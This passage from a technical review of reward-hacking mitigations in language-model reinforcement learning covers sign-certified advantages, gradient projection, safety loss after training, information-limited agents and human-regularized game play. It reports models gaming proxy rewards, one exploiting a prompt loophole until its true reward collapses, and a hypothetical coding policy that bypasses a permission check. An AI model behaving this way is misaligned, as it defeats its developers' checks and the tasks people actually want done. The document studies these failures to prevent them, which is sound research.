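The reason to avoid steep places is that reward hacks are often fragile. A wrong answer might get a high score from the judge only with one particular arrangement of brackets. Suppose the true reward differs by at most $L\delta$ between two replies that are within distance $\delta$ of each other. If the proxy's scores for them differ by more than $K$, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, then the proxy must be wrong about how they compare. Ackermann and colleagues show that the reward model's prediction loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

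$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

where $P$ is the chance that two replies drawn from the policy form such a pair, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. A policy at a flat maximum produces fewer such pairs.

The connection between flatness in the network's parameters and flatness among replies depends on actions varying continuously, but text is discrete. The argument also doesn't cover errors that are flat. If a judge overrates flattery of every kind, small changes to a flattering reply won't reveal the mistake. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could encourage hacking in such a case, though they didn't observe it.

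The method adds little to training time. The program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

The same team also tested periodically resetting the base policy to the current one. In theory, resets do no more than a weaker penalty would, but in an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, no fixed penalty strength worked as well. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time after training with a fixed base and 78.1% with resets, as judged by a larger reward model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets made no difference (82.5% against 82.0%).

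The path of training therefore matters as well as its theoretical endpoint. After each reset, the gradient first grew sharply. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the proxy's error on the policy's own replies. Each new round started where the proxy was more accurate.

### Discounting rewards that might have the wrong sign

In algorithms such as GRPO, a reply's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for a group of replies to the same prompt. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If an error in the reward model flips the advantage's sign, training therefore changes the reply's probability in the wrong direction.

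*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes giving less weight to replies whose sign is uncertain. A typical reward model turns a reply into a list of numbers, its features $h$, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them with weights $w$. The advantage of reply $j$ is then $A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest change to $w$ that could flip its sign has length

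$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies the reply's advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. Suppose a reply has an advantage of 0.6 and its features lie at a distance of 3 from the average. Its $\Delta_j$ is $0.6/3 = 0.2$, so at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the reply counts half as much as usual. At a distance of 12, $\Delta_j$ is $0.6/12 = 0.05$ and the multiplier is −1, so training lowers the reply's probability instead of raising it.

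On Reddit summaries, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 21.0% of comparisons after ordinary training and 60.0% with SignCert-PO, both at $\beta=0.01$. On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, a clear case of reward hacking despite the KL penalty. SignCert-PO instead raised it to 48.6%. The gains mostly shrank as the models grew, and with Qwen models on Reddit summaries, SignCert-PO did about as well as ordinary training.

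SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty. When the penalty's weight $\beta$ was lowered to 0.001, the true reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and ordinary training. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than ordinary training with the same penalty, and better than perfect early stopping would have done. At $\beta=0.01$, ordinary training's true reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats, and that peak was below SignCert-PO's final score.

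These comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. Ackermann and colleagues reached 62.2% on the same summarization task with a Pythia model of the same size, the same larger reward model as judge, and an ordinary KL penalty of carefully tuned strength. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, such as the quality of the proxy, but the 39-point advantage of SignCert-PO is not a reliable estimate of how much it adds to a well-tuned penalty. Each method's settings in the experiments were also chosen using the true reward.

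### Restricting the direction of learning

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves in any direction. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, instead restrict the direction in which the network's weights may change. They first train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and find the $K$ main directions in which each weight matrix changes its outputs. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient $G$ with its projection onto those directions,

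$$G_{\parallel} = U\Lambda U^{\top}G,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the trusted directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the ones that mattered most in clean training.

They tested this on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, which let the model earn reward without solving the problem. Every run of their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model included a KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$. The table shows the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole.

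| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps, and the true reward later fell to zero. A KL penalty of this size did not prevent the collapse, and gradient regularization only delayed it. An automatic checker therefore does not by itself make the penalty unnecessary, because the task may contain a shortcut.

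If the projection allows several directions, it may also only delay hacking. With five or ten, the model avoided the loophole until about step 200. If the reported batch size counts single replies, two epochs take about 190 steps, so the table ends just before that point. With one direction, the proxy reward had not reached the hacking level after 400 steps. The method needs clean examples of the intended behaviour, much as a KL limit needs a trusted base policy. Deng and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole.

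### Safety behaviour after training on checkable tasks

A model that trains only on mathematics might still lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, study when this should happen. For a given prompt, let $s(y)$ be the chance that a reply of type $y$ is safe, $g(y)$ the chance that it succeeds at the task, and $w(y)=e^{g(y)/\beta}$ the factor by which the best policy reweights it. The expected safety of the best policy is the base policy's average of $s\,w$ divided by its average of $w$. Subtracting the base policy's own safety gives

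$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}.$$

If safety and success are independent under the base policy, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged.

Safety and task success can easily be dependent. Suppose 90% of a coding model's replies are safe, and half of those solve the task. The other 10% bypass a permission check and always solve it. With a very small $\beta$, the best policy is the base policy conditioned on success, and only 82% of its replies are safe.

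Cho and colleagues also prove that, even without independence, safety can change by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. In the coding example, this bound is 90 percentage points, while the actual change is 8. If the base policy solves the task less than half the time and $\beta$ is very small, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it rules out no possible change in safety.

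For a harmful request with no checkable answer, every reply earns the same reward, so the formula predicts no change in the replies. But the formula describes an ideal policy that treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, and training on mathematics applies no KL penalty to its replies to harmful requests. The formula doesn't predict how this training affects those replies.

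Cho and colleagues therefore tested models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. On average, reinforcement learning on mathematics or code lowered the rate of harmful replies by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised training on worked solutions raised it by 24.8 points. But the results differed between starting models, as can be seen in the largest collection, which has 1,000 prompts.

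| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
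| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already had weak guardrails. Harmful replies increased in all four of the other reinforcement learning runs. The largest increase was in the 32-billion-parameter model, which started out the safest, and it is too large to be sampling noise. That model's rate of harmful replies barely changed on the four smaller collections.

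This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks damages safety much less than these two kinds of supervised training did, though the supervised models also learned from different data. It doesn't show that the KL penalty was the reason. In their own training runs, Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the largest, also used early stopping, and did no comparison without a penalty.

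### Forgetting during later fine-tuning

Developers often train a model to be safe and then train it again for something else. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how the later training affects safety. They trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on worked solutions to GSM8K problems at a range of learning rates. The farther a model moved from its safety-trained version, the more of its safety it lost. Larger models lost less at a given distance.

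In most settings, the fine-tuned model ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the safety-trained model, although training did not penalize this distance. Beyond about 0.3, the models also stopped being helpful. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore has to stay within a limited KL distance to be useful, but safety can decline a lot within that distance. A distance of this size also guarantees nothing about rare disasters, because 0.1 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over a 500-token reply.

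Sabbaghi and colleagues try to prepare a model for later training in advance. Instead of maximizing the reward of the policy itself, they maximize the lowest reward that any policy within a given KL distance of it could have. The worst such policy multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales, the mirror image of the best policy under a KL penalty. This leads to the objective

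$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ prepares for larger changes. The first term heavily penalizes occasional bad replies. Suppose one policy always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 in 95% of its replies and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.95, but at $\lambda=0.2$ the first term is only 0.575 for it, compared with 0.9 for the consistent policy.

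In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model learned mathematics by reinforcement learning and then had supervised training on code. With the ordinary objective, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 73.0% to 42.3% during the code training. With the robust objective at $\lambda=2$, it fell only to 64.5%, and the two models coded equally well afterwards. The robust objective also preserved more of the safety training during later fine-tuning on general instructions or mathematics.

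One result seems to contradict the idea that staying close to the base policy is safer. When Sabbaghi and colleagues weakened the KL penalty during safety training, the models moved farther from their base and kept more of their safety through later fine-tuning. They considered only distances at which the models remained helpful and gave varied replies, so the finding is limited to that range. They explain that a strong penalty leaves too little room to find a policy whose reward is stable under change. The comparison used their robust objective, so the result may not apply to ordinary training.

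The two results are compatible because they involve different base policies. In safety training, the base policy was a model with weak guardrails, so a policy kept close to it retained some of its willingness to help with harmful requests. Later fine-tuning started from the safety-trained model, and the policy lost what it had learned as it moved away from that model.

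## What happens when an agent may use only a few bits about its surroundings?

A KL limit is only as safe as its base policy. A limit on inputs needs no base policy, because it restricts how much an agent's actions depend on its observations, whatever those actions are. The hope is that an agent with little information can't carry out anything elaborate. An exact theorem in control theory relates the information a controller has to how much more certain it can make a system's state, which isn't the same as how large an effect it can have.

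### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

The theorem first appeared in a short paper by Touchette and Lloyd (2000), *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Let $X$ be the state of a system before a controller acts, $A$ the controller's action, and $X'$ the state afterwards. The controller removes $\Delta H = H(X)-H(X')$ of entropy. A blind controller chooses its action without sensing the state, and $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove from any starting distribution. Then

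$$\Delta H \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A).$$

Each bit of information about the state lets the controller remove at most one bit more than this blind maximum.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a simple proof. Consider only the occasions when the controller takes a particular action $a$. On those occasions the state has the distribution $p(x\mid a)$, and the controller does just what a blind one would do if it started from that distribution and always took action $a$. It therefore removes at most $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$. Averaging over all actions gives

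$$H(X'\mid A) \;\ge\; H(X\mid A) - \Delta H_{\text{blind}}.$$

The final entropy $H(X')$ is at least $H(X'\mid A)$, because ignoring the action can't make the final state more certain. Subtracting this bound from $H(X)$ gives the theorem, since $H(X)-H(X\mid A)$ is the mutual information.

In a simple example, a valve is equally likely to start open or closed, so its state has 1 bit of entropy, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller without a sensor removes no entropy, because flipping a valve in an unknown state leaves its state just as unknown. A controller with a perfect sensor flips the valve only when it is open, so the valve always ends up closed, and the controller has used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the valve ends up open 10% of the time. This leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has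 removed 0.53 bits, equal to the information its actions carry about the valve's original state.

A bit of information from the sensor doesn't always remove a full bit of uncertainty about the valve. If the valve starts out open only 20% of the time, the same sensor provides 0.36 bits of information, but the controller removes only 0.25 bits of uncertainty. If the controller had a third action that closed the valve whatever its state, it wouldn't need a sensor.

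A controller can also waste information by using it badly. Suppose it measures how far a part is from its target, with an error as large as the typical distance, and moves the part by the measured amount. On average, the part ends up as far off as it started, even though the measurement provided half a bit of information. Touchette and Lloyd show that moving the part by half the measured amount instead reduces uncertainty about its position by the full half bit.

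### Why the blind term covers every starting point

The theorem would be false if it compared two controllers that start from the same distribution, though that comparison would be more natural. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, gives a counterexample. The state is a string of five bits, and the controller enters a five-bit guess. A correct guess sets the string to 00000, and a wrong one replaces it with a random string other than 00000. The blind maximum here is 0 bits, which a blind controller reaches if the string is certain from the start.

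Now let the string be one of two equally likely possibilities. A controller that sees which one it is reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind controller guesses right half the time, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.5. From this starting point, one bit of information lowers the final entropy by 3.5 bits.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem also gives a minimum amount of information for some tasks. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow at every step. If they double each time, the controller needs at least 1 bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. A tight limit on inputs can therefore be dangerous if the agent's job is to keep an unstable system steady.

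### More than one step, and goals other than certainty

The theorem covers only one action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak". It guarantees only that, for some strategy, the entropy reduction beyond the blind optimum is at most the sum of the information that the strategy's actions carry about the state at each step. Other strategies may exceed this sum, because it leaves out what a controller remembers from earlier measurements.

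Bania also proves a more general result for any cost that depends on the final state. A controller can't do better than the best blind strategy without using some information, and under mild conditions the improvement is at most the mutual information times a constant that depends on the system. For the part with a normally distributed position, each bit can at best cut the average squared error to a quarter of its previous value.

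In other problems, one bit can help far more. One of Bania's examples amounts to driving a vehicle to a target with controls that may be wired backwards. If both wirings are equally likely, a controller that can't see does best to keep the vehicle still, since any move is as likely to take it away from the target as towards it. A controller that can see makes a small trial move, observes which way the vehicle goes, and then drives it to the target. The 1 bit it has used removes an error equal to the starting distance, whether that is a metre or a kilometre.

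Entropy is a poor measure of success for many goals. *Goal-directed optimisation requires information* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds only if it goes outside with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. If it rains half the time, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time needs at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather. But the Touchette–Lloyd theorem can't show that it needs any, because an agent that always stays at home, and so always fails, has an outcome that is at least as predictable. The paper replaces entropy with the KL divergence between the outcomes and a goal distribution. The resulting bound includes a correction term but still shows that the successful agent must have information about the weather.

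### Why a few bits can have large effects

None of these results limits how much an agent can affect the world. For example, a channel might carry a million-bit message only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password, and output zero otherwise. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through per attempt. A sender who has seen the password can choose all million bits of the output, so observing 50 bits increases the sender's influence by about a million bits.

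A theorem in *Do-Divergence* helps to explain this. It compares what an agent brings about with what would happen if the agent took the same actions equally often, but without regard to its observations $O$. If $Y$ is the outcome, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y)\,\|\,P_{\text{blind}}(Y)\big) \;\le\; I(O;A).$$

This is because mutual information is the KL divergence between the actual distribution of observation-action pairs and the distribution they would have if observations and actions were independent. The outcome depends on the observation and action in the same way in both cases, and passing two distributions through the same process can't increase the divergence between them.

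The post applies this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and closes a door to sort gas molecules into one half of a box. Without any information about the molecules, the demon would get all $n$ of them into that half with probability $2^{-n}$. So it can succeed every time only if its actions carry at least $n$ bits of information about the molecules.

In the password example, suppose the sender wants to transmit one particular message. Seeing the password raises this message's probability of arriving from $2^{-50}$ to 1, a divergence of 50 bits. The divergence doesn't depend on the message's length or on what the message causes once it arrives. Mutual information thus limits how much more likely an agent can make an outcome, but not how important the outcome is.

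The limit is also an average, so it has the same weakness as a KL budget. An agent whose actions carry an average of only 1 bit of information about the password can still open the lock 2.3% of the time, by entering the right password those times and random digits otherwise.

An agent can do harm even when the mutual information between its actions and what it observes while acting is zero. For example, a news program can show every reader the same lurid story, and a machine can run at full speed whatever is in front of it. If a password never changes, an agent can also learn it during training and enter it every time.

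Knowledge from training can be large compared with what an agent takes in at each step. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much someone could learn about an environment by being told which policy is optimal in it. If the environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, and every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the answer is exactly

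$$n\log_2 m \text{ bits}.$$

With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ policies that assign a fixed action to each state. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in the same share of environments, and knowing which one is optimal narrows the possible environments by a factor of $m^n$. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 2,000 bits of information about the environment, although no single action can carry more than 2 bits about the current state. Limiting the information an agent uses while acting does not limit the knowledge built into its policy.

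### Charging an agent for information

The most direct way to train an agent with limited inputs is to subtract a charge for mutual information from its reward. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \beta\, I(S;A).$$

For a single decision, the best policy has the form

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi^*(a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

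This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, except that the base policy is now the agent's own average behaviour. The agent defaults to actions that work well in most states and departs from them only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

Suppose a warehouse robot can either cross an aisle or take a detour. Crossing earns 1 point more than the detour, except on one trip in a thousand, when there is oil on the floor and the detour earns $R$ points more. Without a penalty for using information, the robot would take the detour whenever it saw oil. With a penalty of 1 point per nat of information used, the best policy is to cross even when there is oil, unless $R$ is above about 6.5. If oil appears on only one trip in a million, the threshold rises to about 13.4.

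The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the event's rarity, because responding to a rare event adds little to the average information. An agent with limited inputs can therefore still watch for rare disasters, provided its reward reflects roughly how bad they are. If the robot's reward omits the damage from a fall, limiting its inputs won't make it more careful around oil and may even make it less careful.

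An information bottleneck puts the charge on the agent's internal representation. One network, the encoder, turns the state $s$ into a random representation $z$ with probabilities $\phi(z\mid s)$, and a second network chooses the action from $z$ alone. In the general form that Gu and colleagues give, training minimizes

$$\beta\, I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y),$$

where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is whatever the representation should help to predict. In reinforcement learning, expected reward usually takes the place of the second term.

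Mutual information is hard to compute because it depends on how often each representation occurs across all states. Training therefore penalizes the average of $\log\frac{\phi(z\mid s)}{m(z)}$ instead, where $m$ is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the state. As with a base policy that ignores the state, this average is an upper bound on the information used.

### A refund for what the agent could predict

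An ordinary bottleneck charges for each observation separately, even if it shows nearly the same thing as the last one. A driver who has just seen that the road ahead is straight learns little by looking again. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine designed the method in *Robust Predictable Control*, or RPC, to take account of this. A third network predicts the next representation from the current one and the chosen action, and its prediction takes the place of the fixed distribution $m$. The agent's reward becomes

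$$r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t) - \log\phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the price per unit of information. The second logarithm charges the agent for what it reads from the new observation, and the first refunds the part it had predicted.

For example, suppose the representation can take eight values, and the observation shows which one is correct. An agent that considered all eight equally likely beforehand uses 3 bits from the observation. If it had predicted the correct value with probability one half, it uses 1 bit. If it had predicted the correct value with certainty, it uses 0 bits.

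The agent can reduce its penalty by learning to predict better or by going where prediction is easy. The second option changes its behaviour, which is why the method might make an agent safer as well as simpler. The training program adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the agent within a chosen number of bits.

The best encoder has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, except that the predictor replaces the base policy, so the agent in effect stays close to its own expectations.

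If an observation is missing, the agent can act on its prediction instead. Let $C$ be the information cost of a whole episode in nats, and $R_{\max}$ the highest return that any episode could bring. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent with every observation withheld does almost as well if $C$ is small:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return without observations}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{return with observations}] - R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}.$$

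The proof uses the fact that $C$ limits the KL divergence between the episodes the agent produces with and without observations. If this divergence is small, no event, and so no level of return, can be much more likely in one case than in the other.

The guarantee is useful only for agents that use almost no information from their observations. At $C=0.02$ nats, the loss is at most 10% of $R_{\max}$. At 2 nats, the bound equals $R_{\max}$, so it no longer limits the loss. An agent that uses 0.3 bits per observation, a low rate in the experiments, uses 21 nats over 100 steps. Such agents have to be tested to show that they cope well without observations.

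### How well the compressed agents performed

Eysenbach and colleagues first compared RPC with other bottlenecks at the same bit rate, on four simulated tasks with numerical inputs and two with images. RPC got more reward on almost all of them. On Walker, where a two-legged body must learn to walk, the results at 0.3 bits per observation were as follows:

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| RPC | 3,562 |
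| Bottleneck with a recurrent network, which has a memory | 1,978 |
| Other bottlenecks | About 530 |

These figures show that the refund lets an agent do more with the same information, but they aren't evidence about safety. On another task, a policy limited to 0.3 bits used only 2 of the 50 coordinates in the agent's representation, while one limited to 10 bits used 10. The agent also took more bits from the observations that mattered more for future reward.

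The driving experiments have more to do with safety. In one, a car on a two-way road could use the oncoming lane to pass slower cars, and policies that used fewer bits passed fewer cars. In the other, the car had to stay in its lane, and the reward was the tenth power of the distance travelled, which encouraged aggressive driving. A policy limited to 0.1 bits still kept a longer gap to the car in front. The agent used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, and it avoided this by staying more than 30 metres back.

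This supports the idea that risky manoeuvres tend to require more information, at least on a simulated road. But passing and following distance are only indirect signs of safety. In the passing experiment, the agent at first often crashed into other cars, so Eysenbach and colleagues added a 50-point penalty for crashing. The cautious driving therefore came from both the bit limit and the corrected reward. An agent can also save bits by ignoring other cars, and only the reward makes keeping its distance the better way to do so.

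Other experiments simulated sensor failure by dropping each observation at random with a given probability, which the agents had not encountered in training. RPC filled the gaps with its own predictions, while the baselines included ordinary policies with a separately learned model to predict the missing observations. All the methods did about equally well when no observations were missing, but RPC did better when many were. This matters for safety if a machine has to keep working through a sensor failure, though the experiments show only that the agent keeps earning reward.

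The team also tested deliberate attacks on Ant, a simulated four-legged body. An adversary searched for the small changes to the body's state that would do the most damage. Agents that used 3 or more bits per observation ended up on their backs, while those that used fewer stayed upright. When the adversary instead altered the agent's observations at every step, the agents that used fewer bits scored higher. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest only that compression gives "a modicum of robustness", and they don't claim it is the best defence.

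Using only a few bits should give an agent some protection, because if it ignores 99.9% of the bits it receives, changing one at random will probably have no effect. But an attacker who finds and controls the bits the agent does use can steer it completely. The experiments allowed only small changes to the observation, so they don't cover an attacker who can replace it entirely.

The remaining results concern generalization to conditions that differ from training. Compressed policies performed better when the team made Ant's body heavier or its footing more slippery. An agent that had learned to push an object could reuse its representation to learn three related tasks faster than an agent learning from scratch, although the agent learning from scratch eventually overtook it on the hardest task. A theorem in the same paper bounds how much a policy's return in one sampled environment is likely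 to differ from its average return, and the bound is tighter for policies that use fewer bits.

Compression usually lowers the reward on the original task, and Eysenbach and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable. It can also discourage exploration, because the most informative situations tend to be the hardest to predict. In the example of the vehicle with uncertain controls, an agent that avoids surprises has a reason not to make the trial move. Bania's method does the opposite of RPC and rewards a controller for actions that will yield information. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that an agent could seek information while it explores and use as little as possible when it acts.

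None of these experiments used a proxy reward that an agent could raise at the expense of a separate true reward, so they don't show whether limiting an agent's inputs reduces reward hacking. The do-divergence theorem suggests that such a limit would help only with hacks that depend on close observation. It might stop a driving agent from exploiting a brief gap in traffic, but not from parking permanently on an on-ramp, which takes hardly any information.

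### Hiding the goal or part of the state

A designer can also limit one kind of information and leave the rest unrestricted. In InfoBot, which Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2019, the agent sees both the state and its goal, but the base policy sees only the state. The KL penalty therefore penalizes the agent for letting its goal affect its actions. In a corridor, the agent should keep walking whatever its destination, so it incurs no penalty. At a junction, it has to depart from the base policy to turn toward its goal. InfoBot uses this difference in penalty to find junctions, and it encourages agents in new mazes to explore from them.

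Galashov and colleagues, who proved how the two kinds of limit are related, train the base policy alongside the agent and choose which parts of the state to hide from it. For example, if a simulated body has to walk to a target that the base policy can't see, the base policy learns to walk in general. This helps the agent learn new tasks faster.

Both projects aimed at faster learning and better exploration, and neither result is evidence about safety. But selective hiding avoids one drawback of a general limit, which penalizes the warehouse robot for noticing oil as much as for noticing anything else. For instance, the designers of a shop's support assistant could hide the customer's name and history from the base policy. The assistant would then be penalized for treating customers differently based on these, but not for reading their questions. This works only if the designers know which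 information the agent could misuse.

### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on limiting a policy's inputs has had aims other than safety. Gu and colleagues use a bottleneck to help policies generalize to conditions not encountered in training. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* uses a penalty on mutual information to model a decision-maker who has limited mental resources and so reuses the same actions where possible.

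*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) bounds the trade-off between capability and robustness to attack in vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and written instructions. It measures both as mutual information. Capability is how much the model's action reveals about the correct action, and robustness is how much its normal action reveals about the action it takes under attack. A further term subtracts the information about the attack that leaks into the model's actions. Earlier work on image classifiers had found a similar conflict between accuracy and robustness for particular kinds of data.

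The trade-off fits the results for RPC, where agents that used fewer bits withstood attacks better but usually earned less reward. However, mutual information is an odd measure of robustness for an agent with very limited inputs. A robot that always makes the same movement scores zero because its actions carry no information, even though no attack on its camera can change what it does.

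## Are information-limited policies easier to predict, adjust and correct?

Limiting the information a policy uses can make it easier to predict but harder to correct. For example, a robot that always makes the same movement is easy to predict, but nobody can correct it while it runs. Researchers have tested prediction and adjustment in experiments, but the argument about correction rests mostly on calculation.

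### Agents that play like people

If a policy stays close to human behaviour, people who expect human behaviour should be able to predict it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to follow human drivers' conventions at a four-way stop even if it might have found a different solution by itself. They tested the idea in games, where records of human play are plentiful.

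A program that only imitates strong players tends to play worse than they do. A program that learns by playing against itself is stronger, but people often find its moves hard to understand. Jacob and colleagues combined the two approaches in programs that search ahead for high-reward moves, with a KL penalty for departing from a network that imitates people.

The chess and Go experiments used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that approximately solves a KL-penalized problem, though with the KL divergence reversed. The table shows how often the program's preferred move matched the one a person had chosen.

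| Players to predict | Imitation alone | Search, strong penalty | Search, medium penalty | Search, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Policies with a moderate penalty predicted strong players' moves better than imitation alone did, perhaps because strong players also plan ahead. Some of these policies won more than 90% of games against the imitation network and still predicted human moves better than it did.

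Jacob and colleagues also tested their program on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and need one another's support to win. In their version, the players can't talk. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, the program predicted human moves as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as high. At 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Two earlier programs trained by self-play matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human moves.

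The theorem behind the method guarantees much less than these results suggest. In the long run, the KL divergence from the imitation network is at most $D/\beta$, where $D$ is the highest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, this allows 10 nats per decision, so the evidence for predictability is the measured accuracy rather than the theorem.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used the penalty during reinforcement learning and entered the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a tournament with people. When Diplodocus plans, it models every player with a penalty strength drawn at random from a range, so some play much like people and others mostly pursue reward. It then chooses its own move with a very weak penalty, usually 0.0001.

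The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Seven equal players would each average 14.3%. The margins in the table are one standard error, and the ranks cover the 43 participants, human or not, who played at least five games.

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
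| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a KL penalty toward human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some players | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training against imitations of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus when naming the strongest program and when naming the one they would most like to cooperate with.

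This is good evidence that training an agent to stay near human play makes it more compatible with people, especially given how poorly DORA did. The evidence on predictability is less direct, because nobody asked the players to forecast the program's moves. Bakhtin and colleagues did measure how often each trained network's most likely order matched a person's in about 630 other games. Networks trained without the penalty drifted from human play, including one that began by imitating it, while Diplodocus-High stayed close. But in the tournament, Diplodocus added a search with a very weak penalty, so the moves it played may have been less human-like than its network's.

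With language models, people may try to predict the trained policy from its base policy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning does predict its later behaviour on matters of alignment, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically. The forecasts improved when they also took into account how much the reward favoured each behaviour. If a fraction $p$ of replies show a behaviour, its log-odds $L$ change at a rate of roughly

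$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p),$$

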